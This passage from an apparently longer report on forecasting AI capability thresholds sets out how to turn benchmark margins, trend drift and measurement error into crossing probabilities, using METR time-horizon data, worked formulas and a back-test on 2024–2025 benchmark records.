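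The public tasks probably had not leaked into Opus 4.6's training data, although the fall makes it look as if they had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Nearly all of the fall came from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks, and Opus 4.6 was also strong on similar tasks elsewhere. METR suspects that the result mainly reflects how much a few tasks can matter, which here was about three quarters of a doubling.

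Faulty tasks can lower a score, when a confusing description makes a model fail work it could do, or raise it, when a loose scoring rule gives credit for work the model hasn't done. In January, METR removed 15 of its original 170 tasks and revised 53, generally because of such problems, and added 73 others. On the new set, the measured time horizon rose 55% for GPT-5 and fell 57% for one early version of GPT-4. The analysis can contain errors too. In March, METR fixed a mistake in its curve fitting, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

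### The luckiest score becomes the record

A frontier score is the best of many results, and the best of many noisy results is usually too high. Suppose several models can each solve 60% of a certain kind of task, and testers give each model its own random set of 200. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The more models the testers try, the higher the best score will be on average, even though the models are equally good.

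| Equally good models | Best score, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% |
| 2 | 62.0% |
| 5 | 64.0% |
| 10 | 65.3% |
| 20 | 66.5% |

The bias is smaller when all the models attempt the same tasks, because an easy set raises every score. It is also small when one model is far ahead of the rest. But a lucky record stands until a later model beats it, so progress can look fast for a month and then seem to stop.

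The cleanest remedy is to retest the record-holding model on fresh tasks. If that is impossible, a forecaster can adjust the record score towards the average. Suppose comparable models average 60%, with a standard deviation of 4 points in true ability and 3.5 points in measurement noise. Real differences account for 4²/(4² + 3.5²), or 57%, of the variance in scores. A record of 68% is 8 points above average, and keeping 57% of that lead gives an estimate of about 64.5%.

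This correction is right for a forecast about ability. A forecast of whether a published score will reach the threshold should include the chance of a lucky score, since that would also count as a crossing.

### Stronger models that outsiders have not tested

METR's time-horizon chart covers public models, and METR warns against treating it as a complete record of the most capable ones. Its page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a result. Measuring a model typically takes at least one or two weeks, and publication can come much later.

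The gap to internal models is harder to estimate. Outsiders can assume a lead in months and convert it into doublings. If the best internal model is two months ahead of the best public one, the true frontier is 0.6 doublings higher at the current pace. With a six-month lead it is 1.7 doublings higher, so the longest time horizon is more than three times the longest on the public chart. The lead shrinks when a company releases its strongest model and grows again as the company trains the next one.

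This gap isn't an error in a forecast that covers only public models, but it is still useful to know about because a strong internal model may be the next public release. In August 2026, OpenAI's warning about Astra was a good reason to expect a jump in public hacking scores that no trend fitted to earlier scores could have shown.

### What more testing can fix

Adding tasks reduces the noise from a small sample and averages out independent errors in the human times. It also reduces the bias in the record, although testing more models increases that bias. Adding tasks can't correct for a weak scaffold used on all of them, an error shared across the human times, or the absence of internal models. It dilutes contamination only if the added tasks are private or new.

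Adding more benchmarks has the same limit as adding more polls: it leaves any error that they all share.

METR found similar trends in other fields, but a critic writing at Transformer objects that those benchmarks share many faults with its software benchmark: guessed human times, unrealistic tasks, and developers who train their models for all of them. These shared faults are a good reason not to count each benchmark as independent evidence about today's level. They could also distort the trend. A fixed error would leave the slope unchanged, but if developers train harder for the benchmarks each year, scores will rise faster than ability.

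A forecaster who knows the direction of a shared error should shift the estimate as well as widen the interval around it. Suppose weak prompting lowers the measured score by between zero and one doubling, with every value equally likely. The best estimate of the frontier is then half a doubling above the measured score, with an added standard deviation of 0.29 doublings. Widening the interval without shifting the estimate would leave the forecast too low on average.

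### Why intervals widen as a test saturates

Near a benchmark's maximum score, a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated ability. The table gives the standard error for a test with 100 tasks, in percentage points and in log-odds.

| Score | Error in points | Error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.25 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 0.46 |
| 98% | 1.4 | 0.71 |

As scores rise, the measurement seems to become more precise in points but becomes much less precise in log-odds, because the log-odds estimate depends on a handful of failures. A model that scores 98% on a 100-task benchmark has failed only two tasks, and one more or one fewer failure would change the estimate considerably.

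METR ran into this problem in early 2026. On its old tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and the top of the 95% interval was 4.4 times that estimate. METR then increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and the top of the interval fell to 2.3 times the new estimate.

The improvement lasted only until the next model. In early March, after correcting its curve fitting, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra counted 19 tasks in the set longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. No task was longer than 30 hours. Because the set had so few tasks that the model could not do, METR could hardly tell a time horizon of 20 hours from one of 60.

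The interval was also lopsided, reaching 1.2 doublings below the estimate and 2.5 above it. At the four-month doubling time METR was then estimating, that is about five months of progress below and ten above. A forecaster who replaced it with a symmetric error would have underestimated the chance that the model was already far above the estimate.

When a benchmark runs out of tasks that are hard for a model, the model's estimated time horizon depends more on the assumed shape of the curve, and even on results from very easy tasks. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 even though its performance was strictly better. This happened because failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted logistic curve, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Replacing the logistic curve with other reasonable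 curves lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 35%, still within METR's wide intervals.

### Crossings that testers detect late or never

Level error can also delay the discovery that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) built a simple mathematical model of this delay in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. AI becomes one level more dangerous at each time step, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the threshold is at level 5. Testers report the highest level of danger that any test has demonstrated. The tests can miss danger, but they never raise false alarms.

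Each level has a test sensitivity, which describes how well the tests cover it. The chance of still having missed the crossing when AI reaches level 10 is

exp(−total sensitivity between levels 5 and 10).

With a sensitivity of 0.5 per level, the total is 2.5 and the chance of missing the crossing is 8%. When testers detect it, they are 1.5 steps late on average. Making the tests four times as sensitive cuts that delay to half a step.

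Missing the crossing becomes much more likely if good tests stop just above the threshold. Suppose sensitivity is still 0.5 up to level 6 but only 0.1 beyond it, perhaps because nobody had the money to build harder tests. The total falls to 0.9, and the chance of missing the crossing rises to 41%. If the threshold lies well inside the poorly tested region, the chance exceeds 80%. Bova and colleagues chose these numbers only as illustrations, but the results support building tests for levels beyond the threshold before models reach those levels.

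Bova (2025) added realistic costs in *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation*. The simulations use METR's original seven-month doubling time and test a new model every three months from 2025 to 2030. In METR's data, a task that takes people twice as long typically costs about twice as much to run. A full evaluation covers tasks that the model solves between 10% and 90% of the time. When the budget is too small, the testers drop the hardest tasks first.

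Bova compared two ways of deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold of roughly two weeks. One fits a logistic curve and reads off the time horizon, as METR does. The other adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, which Bova considers close to normal practice. The time-horizon method detected the crossing at about the right time even after large budget cuts. The weighted score worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets, it detected the crossing late or not at all, and it missed the crossing more often as the budget shrank.

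Suppose a test has five levels of difficulty, worth 1 to 5 points, and the threshold is 10 out of 15. If the testers drop the hardest level, the maximum score is 10, and a model has to solve everything else perfectly to reach the threshold. If they also drop level four, the maximum is 6, and no model can reach the threshold. A fitted curve avoids this problem because it can extend beyond the hardest task in the test.

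But the simulations probably make the time-horizon method look better than it is. Bova's simulated models follow a logistic curve with a fixed slope, whereas the slopes Bova found in METR's real data vary considerably. A fitted curve becomes fragile when few hard tasks remain, as it did for Opus 4.6. Testers who cannot afford hard tasks should still prefer the curve to a weighted score, but they should expect a very wide interval around the result.

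## How does a margin become a probability of crossing by a given date?

A forecaster can calculate the probability of a crossing by a given date from today's margin, the estimated drift and the estimated size of the errors in both. The arithmetic is almost the same as for an election. The main difference is that forecasters expect the frontier score to rise but a candidate's support to stay roughly constant.

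### The crossing formula

Every quantity has to be on the same scale, such as log-odds or doublings of the time horizon. For example, the margin between Astra's 42.4% on ExploitGym and a proxy line at 60% is 0.71 in log-odds.

Let d be the margin, μ the drift per month and h the lead time in months. After h months the frontier should have risen by μh, so it should stand μh − d above the line, or below it if that number is negative. Three errors surround this expectation: the level error s, shocks with a typical size of K in one month, and an error of u per month in the estimated drift. If they are independent, their variances add up to

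V(h) = s² + K²h + u²h².

The last two terms grow with lead time as they did in the cost forecasts, while the level error stays the same. The probability that the frontier is at or above the line after h months is

P = Φ( (μh − d) / √V(h) ).

The fraction in brackets is the expected distance past the line, measured in standard deviations. Φ, the bell-curve function from the election models, converts that distance into a probability: 2% at −2, 16% at −1, 50% at 0, 84% at 1 and 98% at 2. Most spreadsheet programs include Φ as NORM.S.DIST.

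Farmer and Lafond use the same calculation to ask when solar panels will become cheaper than a competing technology. They measure the gap as a difference in the logarithm of cost. Their variance includes only shocks and drift error because they treat today's prices as known.

Adding the variances is only right if the errors are independent. A lucky result on the latest model makes today's frontier look too high and the drift look too fast, so those two errors are correlated. An error that shifts every model's score equally doesn't correlate them, because it moves the trend line without changing its slope. The time horizon's errors seem to be mostly of this second kind, because changing the human times in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis moved the time horizons far more than the doubling time. Independence is therefore a reasonable approximation here.

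### An illustrative forecast

Suppose the proxy line is a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. No developer uses this figure as a threshold, and the error sizes below are plausible guesses, so the results illustrate the method and are not a reliable forecast.

The calculation starts from the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models in November 2026. The margin to 160 hours is log₂(160/27), or 2.57 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the drift is 0.278 doublings a month.

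The level error is 0.8 doublings. For comparison, METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is as wide as that of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.93 doublings. Shocks are 0.3 doublings per square-root month, or about one doubling over a year. The drift error is 0.05 doublings a month, which is the error that shocks of this size would produce in a drift estimated from three years of data (0.3/√36).

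At six months the expected rise is 1.67 doublings, which leaves the frontier 0.90 doublings short of the line. The variance is 0.64 + 0.54 + 0.09 = 1.27, so the standard deviation is 1.13. The line is therefore 0.80 standard deviations above the expected level, and the probability of crossing it by then is Φ(−0.80), or 21%.

| Months ahead | Expected rise | √V | Chance of being above the line | Chance with no level error |
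|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 doublings | 0.97 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.67 | 1.13 | 21% | 13% |
| 9 | 2.50 | 1.29 | 48% | 47% |
| 12 | 3.33 | 1.44 | 70% | 74% |
| 18 | 5.00 | 1.75 | 92% | 94% |

The expected path reaches the threshold after 9.2 months. The probability of crossing by that date is 50%, however large the errors are. More uncertainty raises the probability of crossing by any earlier date, because crossing that early requires faster progress than expected, and lowers the probability of crossing by any later date.

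For a forecast of a figure that METR will publish, the last column is closer, because most of the level error then cancels.

The margin also depends on the scale used to measure it. A forecaster could use Nguyen and Fithian's curve of task difficulty instead of counting doublings, but their tasks stop at about 30 hours, so the curve from there to 160 hours is extrapolated. The 12-month probability would be 81% if the last doubling before the threshold took half as much progress as an ordinary one, and 57% if it took one and a half times as much.

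A drift error of 0.05 also makes little allowance for a real change of pace. A return to the old seven-month doubling time would be 2.7 standard deviations away, a chance of well under 1%. The three weighted scenarios used earlier allow for such a change better. Applying the formula to each and averaging the results with the same weights gives probabilities of crossing of 4%, 24% and 66% within three, six and twelve months.

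### Why the level error dominates at short notice

At three months, the level error makes up 69% of the variance, shocks 29% and drift error 2%. Shocks contribute as much variance as the level error after about seven months, and drift error does after 16 months. The frontier can hardly move the 2.57 doublings needed to cross the line in the next few weeks. A crossing in that time would be much more likely to happen because the frontier was already closer to the line than the tests showed.

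Better measurement therefore changes the near-term forecast far more than better trend-fitting does. Halving the level error to 0.4 doublings cuts the three-month probability from 4% to 0.5%, while halving the drift error leaves it close to 4%. Raising the level error to 1.2 doublings, the size of the systematic error that ErnestScribbler considered, increases the three-month probability to 9% but lowers the 12-month probability only from 70% to 67%.

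A forecaster who leaves out the level error will put the chance of a crossing in the next quarter at one in 1,500, when it is closer to one in 28. A developer might reasonably ignore the first risk but prepare for the second.

### When the tails should be heavier

If the forecaster estimates the size of the shocks from only a few past changes, a t-distribution should replace Φ, as in the cost forecasts. With 30 or more changes, the two distributions are almost the same.

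Replacing the bell curve with a t-distribution matters most when the line is many standard deviations away. In the three-month forecast with no level error, the line is 3.2 standard deviations away. The bell curve gives a 0.07% probability of crossing, while a t-distribution based on five past changes gives 1.6%, about 24 times as much. The choice makes little difference when the line is near the middle of the distribution. In the full 12-month forecast, the same t-distribution changes the probability from 70% to 69%.

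For the full three-month forecast it gives 7% instead of 4%. That is too high, because only the shocks and the drift error are estimated from the short history, and the level error is estimated from separate evidence. Simulating each error separately will give the right probability, which lies between the two figures.

There is less evidence for tails heavier than this. When Farmer and Lafond pooled their forecast errors across technologies and lead times, the errors followed the expected t-distribution, even though the data included several technologies whose trends had clearly broken. Madeka tried a t-distribution for the noise in 2016 state results and got probabilities very close to those from a normal distribution. Neither result is much evidence about AI, where a new training method could bring a larger jump than any in the record. A forecaster who believes in such a jump should model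 it as an explicit scenario with a stated probability, so that others can dispute that probability.

If the level error is lopsided, as it was for Opus 4.6, a simulation can draw it from a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve.

### A model can cross on any day

Only the final day's vote decides an election, so a candidate who leads all summer and falls behind in November loses. Madeka's model, for instance, simulates 10,000 possible paths of the national vote and uses only the endpoint of each. A forecast of whether a model will cross a capability threshold by December, however, has to count a crossing in March, even if the model is below the threshold again by December.

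A first-passage probability is the chance that a moving quantity reaches a line at any time up to a given date. The simplest case is a random walk with no drift, where up and down steps are equally likely. Once a path touches the line, it is therefore equally likely to end above or below it. Every path that ends above the line must have touched it, so the chance of touching the line is twice the chance of ending above it.

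Drift makes the paths and their mirror images unequally likely, and the formula needs an extra factor to correct for this. For a walk with drift μ and shocks K that starts a distance d below the line, the first-passage probability is

P(reach the line by h) = Φ( (μh − d) / (K√h) ) + e^(2μd/K²) × Φ( −(μh + d) / (K√h) ).

The first term is the chance of being above the line at the end. The second is the chance of having crossed it and fallen back. In the illustrative forecast, with shocks as the only source of error, the first term is 77% at 12 months. In the second term, the factor is about 7.6 million and Φ is about 7 in a billion, and their product is 5%. The total is about 82%. (With smaller shocks the factor can become too large for a computer to store, so software should add the logarithms of the two parts before converting back.)

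This correction should include only real movement, because treating measurement noise as movement counts false crossings as real ones. Suppose that a model's true time horizon is one doubling below the line and never changes, and that each test has an independent error of 0.8 doublings. A single test has an 11% chance of landing above the line, and the chance that at least one of ten tests does so is 67%.

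The level error and the drift error are fixed but unknown, so they cannot make the frontier wander across the threshold. The right procedure is to apply the first-passage formula to each plausible pair of starting level and drift, with shocks as the only source of randomness, and then average the resulting probabilities.

| Months ahead | Above the line at the end | Reached at any time | Reached, if all error counts as movement |
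|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| 6 | 21% | 25% | 28% |
| 12 | 70% | 75% | 78% |

Even the correct version can overstate the chance of a crossing, because it assumes the score can fall, and the frontier score is a record, which cannot. The formula still fits if the walk describes the newest leading models, some of which do worse than their predecessors, because the record is then the highest point the walk has reached. But if the forecaster estimated the drift and shocks from the records themselves, a score that crosses the line stays above it. The chance of having crossed is then the chance of being above the line at the end, so the first column is the better estimate. The difference is at most about five points here, less than the effect of the assumed pace.

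### Jumps at model releases

At short lead times, a forecast should also allow for records that move in jumps at model releases instead of a little every day.

To build a forecast from releases, count only those that set a new record. Let j be the average gain from one of them, g the typical variation around that average, and e the error in the average itself. If n such releases arrive before the date, the chance that the frontier is above the line is

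P(n) = Φ( (nj − d) / √(s² + ng² + n²e²) ).

The forecast is the average of P(n) over the possible values of n, weighted by their probabilities.

For the illustrative forecast, suppose a record-setting release arrives every two months on average and adds 0.56 doublings, which keeps the pace at one doubling every 3.6 months. Records on the Epoch Capabilities Index have recently come about that often. With g at 0.36 and e at 0.1, the overall spread after six months is about the same as before.

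| Record-setting releases before the date | Chance of being above the line |
|---|---|
| 0 | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 57% |
| 6 | 72% |

Suppose there is a 50% chance of three releases in the next six months, and a 25% chance each of two and four. The weighted average probability of crossing is 21%, the same as in the smooth version. Over three months at the usual pace, one and two releases are equally likely, and the probability is again 4%.

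The two versions give different probabilities when the forecaster knows something about the release schedule. If the leading companies have all just released new models, and the next three months are equally likely to bring one record or none, the probability falls to 0.6%. If three strong models are due in that time, it rises to 20%. A smooth trend gives 4% in both situations.

The forecaster can also give a particular release its own expected gain. Claude Opus 4.6, which Cotra notes came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, raised the measured time horizon by about 1.26 doublings, more than twice the average assumed here. Part of that gain may have been measurement error, so the forecaster should estimate g from differences between well-measured models where possible. Otherwise, measurement noise will enter the forecast twice, through both g and s.

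Records only jump upwards, so the release version needs no first-passage correction. The bell curve in P(n) is slightly wrong because, with these numbers, it makes about one jump in 16 negative. A simulation can avoid this by drawing the jumps from a distribution that has only positive values, such as the gamma.

### When the line itself is uncertain

So far the line has been a single number, which is what a question about a published score needs. But a forecaster who cares about the capability threshold behind the score may have only a rough idea of where the line should be, and can then treat its position as a distribution.

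If the position of the line follows a bell curve on the chosen scale, with standard deviation r, the forecaster adds r² to V(h). Suppose the best guess is still 160 hours, but r is one doubling, so the line could easily be at 80 or 320. The three-month probability rises from 4% to 11%, and the 12-month probability falls from 70% to 67%. An uncertain line has the same effect as a larger level error, since in both cases the forecaster doesn't know the true distance to the line today.

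For other shapes, the forecaster calculates a probability for each possible line and averages the probabilities. Averaging the lines first gives the wrong answer. If half the experts put the line at 80 hours and half at 320, the probabilities of crossing within three months are 22% and 0.2%, which average 11%. A single line at 160 hours, midway between them on the doubling scale, gives 4%.

Real disagreements about where a line falls can be far larger. In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the scenario *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder", able to do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Each had to guess the time horizon this would require. Jurkovic's central guess was a month and a half of work, with an 80% range from 16 to 4,000 hours. Lifland's was ten years, with a range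 from one month to 1,200 years.

Those ranges correspond to standard deviations of 3.1 doublings for Jurkovic and 5.4 for Lifland, compared with 0.8 for the level error in the illustrative forecast. At their central doubling time of 4.5 months, one standard deviation of the line equals 14 months of progress for Jurkovic and two years for Lifland. Improving today's measurements could not make such a forecast precise. The two simulations still had the same median year, 2027, partly because both forecasters gave a large chance that doublings would keep getting faster. The 80% interval extended to 2033 for Jurkovic and to 2039 for Lifland.

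A wide distribution for the line also implies some chance that the frontier has already passed it. With r at one doubling, the formula gives 2% at zero lead time. If other evidence rules this out, for example because experts have tested today's best model and found that it falls short, the forecaster should remove that part. With P(0) as the probability at zero lead time, the corrected forecast is

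(P(h) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)),

which lowers the three-month figure from 11% to about 9%.

A line can also move. A hacking threshold that refers to well-defended systems becomes harder to reach as defences improve. Farmer and Lafond's comparison of two technologies covers this case. The relevant drift is the difference between the two drifts, and the two variances add. If the 160-hour line rose by one doubling a year, the 12-month probability would fall from 70% to 44%, before adding any uncertainty about how fast the line rises.

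### The procedure in steps

A short program can simulate all the complications together, whereas the formulas can handle only one at a time.

1. Write down the question in full, including the models, test conditions and date. State whether the line is a score that somebody will publish or a level of real ability.

2. Choose a scale with no ceiling on which past progress has been roughly steady. Convert the frontier score and the line to that scale, and subtract to get the margin d.

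3. Estimate the level error s. Shift the starting point if there is a known bias, such as weak prompting. For a question about a published score, leave out any error that the future score will share with today's, and add the chance error of the future test.

4. Estimate the drift, the shocks and the drift error from the longest record over which the pace seems to have been stable. If the pace may change, write down two or more scenarios with weights.

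5. Convert the drift into releases: how many records are likely before the date, how much each one typically adds, and how much the gains vary. Include any release that a company has announced.

6. Describe the line as a single number, a short list with weights, or a distribution.

7. Simulate one possible future. Draw the starting level, the line and the pace once and keep them fixed, because they are unknown facts and do not change from month to month. Then draw the dates and gains of the releases, add up the gains, and record whether the total reaches the line by the date.

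8. Repeat this 10,000 times. The probability is the share of futures in which the frontier reaches the line. At 21%, the random error from using 10,000 runs is only 0.4 percentage points, far smaller than the doubt about the inputs.

9. Compare the result with the crossing formula, using the same margin, drift and variances. A large gap means either that the distributions are very lopsided or that the program has a mistake. Such mistakes do happen. In a second model, which started from a benchmark of AI research tasks, Lifland and Jurkovic later found that their code had left out a subtraction and an addition when it calculated how much AI would speed up research. The error had moved the median date by about nine months.

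10. Change one input at a time and publish the results next to the main probability. In the illustrative forecast, a doubling time of seven months instead of 3.6 lowers the 12-month probability from 70% to 28%, while raising the level error by half lowers it only to 67%. Anyone who disagrees with the forecast can then see which input the disagreement is about.

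## Do the probabilities hold up on past benchmarks?

A forecaster might estimate a 21% chance of crossing a threshold within six months and a 70% chance within a year, but can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether those probabilities are reliable. The best available check is to back-test the method on past benchmarks.

### A forecast from February 2025

Pimpale and colleagues (2025) ran one of the closest published tests in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They compared six ways of predicting a model's benchmark score. One-step methods predict the score directly from the model's release date or training compute. Two-step methods first predict a general measure of ability, then use that to predict the score. One such measure is the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Another is PC-1, the weighted average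 of several benchmark scores that captures the most variation among models.

In a back-test of all six methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard, predicting PC-1 from release date and then the benchmark score from PC-1 worked best. Using the Elo rating in place of PC-1 came a close second. This makes sense if a general measure averages out the quirks of single tests and so has a steadier trend.

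Pimpale and colleagues then used the Elo version to forecast scores for the start of 2026. On SWE-bench Verified, they expected about 55% from a simple agent and 87% from the best agents. The record at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, set by Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified* page. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6% on 16 April 2026, so the forecast was about three and a half months early. The forecast trend reached 90% around March 2026. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists Claude Mythos at 93.9%.

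The forecast was too high by 0.46 in log-odds, which is small compared with the differences between benchmarks that year. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method might instead be too conservative, because it ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts differ by 1.7 in log-odds, which is more than scores on SWE-bench Verified rose in all of 2025. A forecaster who got the trend exactly right but confused the two kinds of agent would have missed by far more than they did.

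### Tests on earlier generations of models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using thousands of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. To estimate how high a score developers can get from a given amount of training compute, they drew an S-shaped curve of score against compute with 98% of models below it. They then checked whether 98% of the next period's models also fell below the curve, using four periods up to March 2025.

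On four of the six benchmarks, the share stayed within two points of 98%. On the hardest problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, newer models beat the curve more often than expected, most clearly in the earliest comparison. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's calibration error was 2.2%, compared with 3.6% for a constant that did not depend on compute.

Only 2% of models are supposed to beat the curve, so an error of two percentage points can mean that twice as many do. The test was also easier than forecasting the frontier, because it covered only about one quarter ahead and left out the models most likely to set records, which are those trained with more compute than earlier ones.

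Predictions become less accurate over longer time gaps. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method that predicts a new model's ability by comparing its answers with those of older reference models. For models from early 2026 on science questions, the squared error was 0.25 with references from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025, and 10.39 with references from 2023. The typical error, which is the square root of these figures, grew by about 40% over the first step and more than sixfold over the whole range. These results show how quickly evidence about old models can become less useful, although the method doesn't extend a trend line.

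*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) tested simple forecasts on 19 open models whose abilities stayed fixed while the questions became newer. Predicting that next year's accuracy would equal this year's gave errors about a third smaller than predicting the average of all past years. A "no change" forecast is therefore a strong baseline when the model stays the same, but it should do much worse for frontier scores, which trend strongly upward.

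A good fit to past data can't replace any of these tests. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models to METR's time horizons. The models match the past about equally well, with nearly identical calibration, but disagree strongly about the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) found that S-shaped growth fitted METR's data better than exponential growth, though its model had more parameters than METR's exponential. According to the paper, further rapid gains depend on another breakthrough as large as reasoning models. METR's doubling time has since shortened to 3.6 months, so growth has not levelled off yet.

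Fitted ceilings can prove wrong even sooner. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted growth curves to record scores up to December 2025. The best curve for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, levelled off at 92%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 93.2% that same December, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 94.4% in March, according to There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* page. Both scores are only slightly above the ceiling, but a forecaster who took it literally would have given a score of 93% no chance. For HumanEval, a programming test, the best curve levelled off at an impossible 104%.

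### Twelve questions from the end of 2024

The back-test below is a new calculation, not a published result. It makes forecasts for six benchmarks as of 31 December 2024, covering the following twelve months. Cybench contains hacking tasks from professional competitions, OSWorld tests simple jobs on a computer, and FrontierMath contains extremely hard mathematics problems. The others are GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench.

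| Benchmark | Record at end of 2024 | Record at end of 2025 | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 80.9% | 0.5 |
| Cybench | 35% | 82% | 2.1 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 72.6% | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40.7% | 0.8 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.13 | 1.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 77% | 93.2% | 1.4 |

The scores for the first five benchmarks come from Epoch AI's analysis of a survey of forecasters. For GPQA Diamond, the 2024 score comes from Epoch AI's own runs and the 2025 score from OpenAI. RE-Bench scores can exceed 1, the level of human experts, so its log-odds use the estimated maximum of 1.82 as the ceiling.

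Each benchmark gets two proxy lines, which are the first two of 50%, 80% and 95% that lie above its starting score. (For RE-Bench these are percentages of 1.82.)

Of the six benchmarks, only GPQA Diamond has a long enough series of dated scores here to estimate a drift. The record score in Epoch AI's runs was 31% in mid-2023, then 35%, 42%, 47%, 54%, 62% and 77% at the ends of the next six quarters. Its log-odds rose by 2.01 over those 18 months, or 1.34 a year, with a typical shock of 0.20 a quarter.

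When drift is estimated from six quarters and the forecast looks four quarters ahead, shocks and drift error together have a variance of 0.26. Chance error in the future test adds about 0.04, so the forecast error for GPQA Diamond has a standard deviation of 0.55.

The other five benchmarks are assigned GPQA Diamond's drift, although their own may be faster or slower. An extra standard deviation of 0.6 accounts for this and raises their total standard deviation to 0.81. The 0.6 is a guess made after the results were known, but using 0.3 or 1.0 instead changes the final Brier score by less than 0.01.

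The crossing formula then gives a probability for each line. On Cybench, for example, the margin from 35% to 50% is 0.62, so the probability is Φ((1.34 − 0.62)/0.81), or 81%.

| Benchmark | Nearer line | Probability | Reached? | Farther line | Probability | Reached? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 80% | 86% | yes | 95% | 20% | no |
| Cybench | 50% | 81% | yes | 80% | 21% | yes |
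| OSWorld | 50% | 60% | yes | 80% | 7% | no |
| FrontierMath | 50% | 59% | no | 80% | 7% | no |
| RE-Bench | 50% | 79% | yes | 80% | 18% | no |
| GPQA Diamond | 80% | 98% | yes | 95% | 23% | no |

The probabilities add up to 5.6 expected crossings, and models reached six of the twelve lines. The next table compares their Brier score with those of simpler forecasts. The two constant rules use the true frequencies from 2025, which nobody knew in advance, so they are harder to beat than the constant rules a forecaster could have used at the time.

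| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No change, so 0% for every line | 0.50 |
| Straight line in percentage points | 0.33 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 |
| Straight line in log-odds | 0.17 |
| 83% for every nearer line, 17% for every farther one | 0.14 |
| Crossing formula | 0.11 |

Both straight-line forecasts extend GPQA Diamond's past pace and assign a probability of 100% to any threshold they reach and 0% to the rest. Measured in percentage points, that pace is 31 a year, which would have taken SWE-bench Verified to 102%. Switching to log-odds halves the score because it removes impossible results like this one. Adding a spread lowers the score further because a wrong forecast of 59% is penalized less than a wrong forecast of 100%.

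The crossing formula's advantage over the rule of 83% and 17% is much less impressive. Nearly all of it comes from FrontierMath, where the formula gave the nearer line 59%. On the other benchmarks, the formula's probabilities reflected little more than the fact that a near line is easier to reach than a far one.

The formula's largest miss was on Cybench, where it gave models a 21% chance of reaching the 80% line. They reached it, and this one question accounts for almost half of the total penalty. The miss is concerning because Cybench is the hacking test and the formula erred towards too little warning.

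A different scale would have made the result much worse. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test with four options, and correcting its past scores for guessing raises the estimated drift from 1.34 to 2.17 a year. A careful forecaster could well have applied the corrected drift to the other tests, most of which are much harder to score on by guessing. The formula's Brier score would then have been 0.20, which is better than always forecasting 50% but worse than the rule of 83% and 17%.

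The result also depends on which lines are chosen. If the lines are the first two levels above the starting score from the list 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 95%, models reached ten of the twelve. The formula scores 0.11 with the original drift and 0.12 with the drift corrected for guessing, so the correction hardly matters here. The best constant forecast, 83%, scores 0.14, so the formula keeps a small lead.

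### The starting score can decide the forecast

On 20 December 2024, eleven days before the forecast date, OpenAI announced results for o3, an unreleased reasoning model. They raised the record on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%, and on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. In log-odds, the gains over the following year were 1.2 on SWE-bench Verified and 3.5 on FrontierMath when measured from the records before o3, but 0.5 and 0.8 when measured from o3's scores. Somebody could therefore make progress look fast or slow by choosing the starting point.

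FrontierMath shows how much the starting score can change a probability. Suppose the proxy line had been 40%, which models barely reached by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's run of the released o3 gave a third possible starting score, 10%. The table uses the same drift and spread for all three starting scores.

| Starting score | Margin in log-odds | Probability of reaching 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 24%, OpenAI's result for o3 | 0.75 | 77% |
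| 10%, Epoch AI's later run of o3 | 1.79 | 29% |
| 2%, the record before o3 | 3.49 | 0.4% |

A forecaster using the record from early December would have called a crossing almost impossible. Knowing about the latest model matters more here than any adjustment to the drift. Choosing between 24% and 10% is harder, because it depends on which version of a model counts and how much computing power the testers may use. Whoever writes the question has to specify both before anyone calculates a probability.

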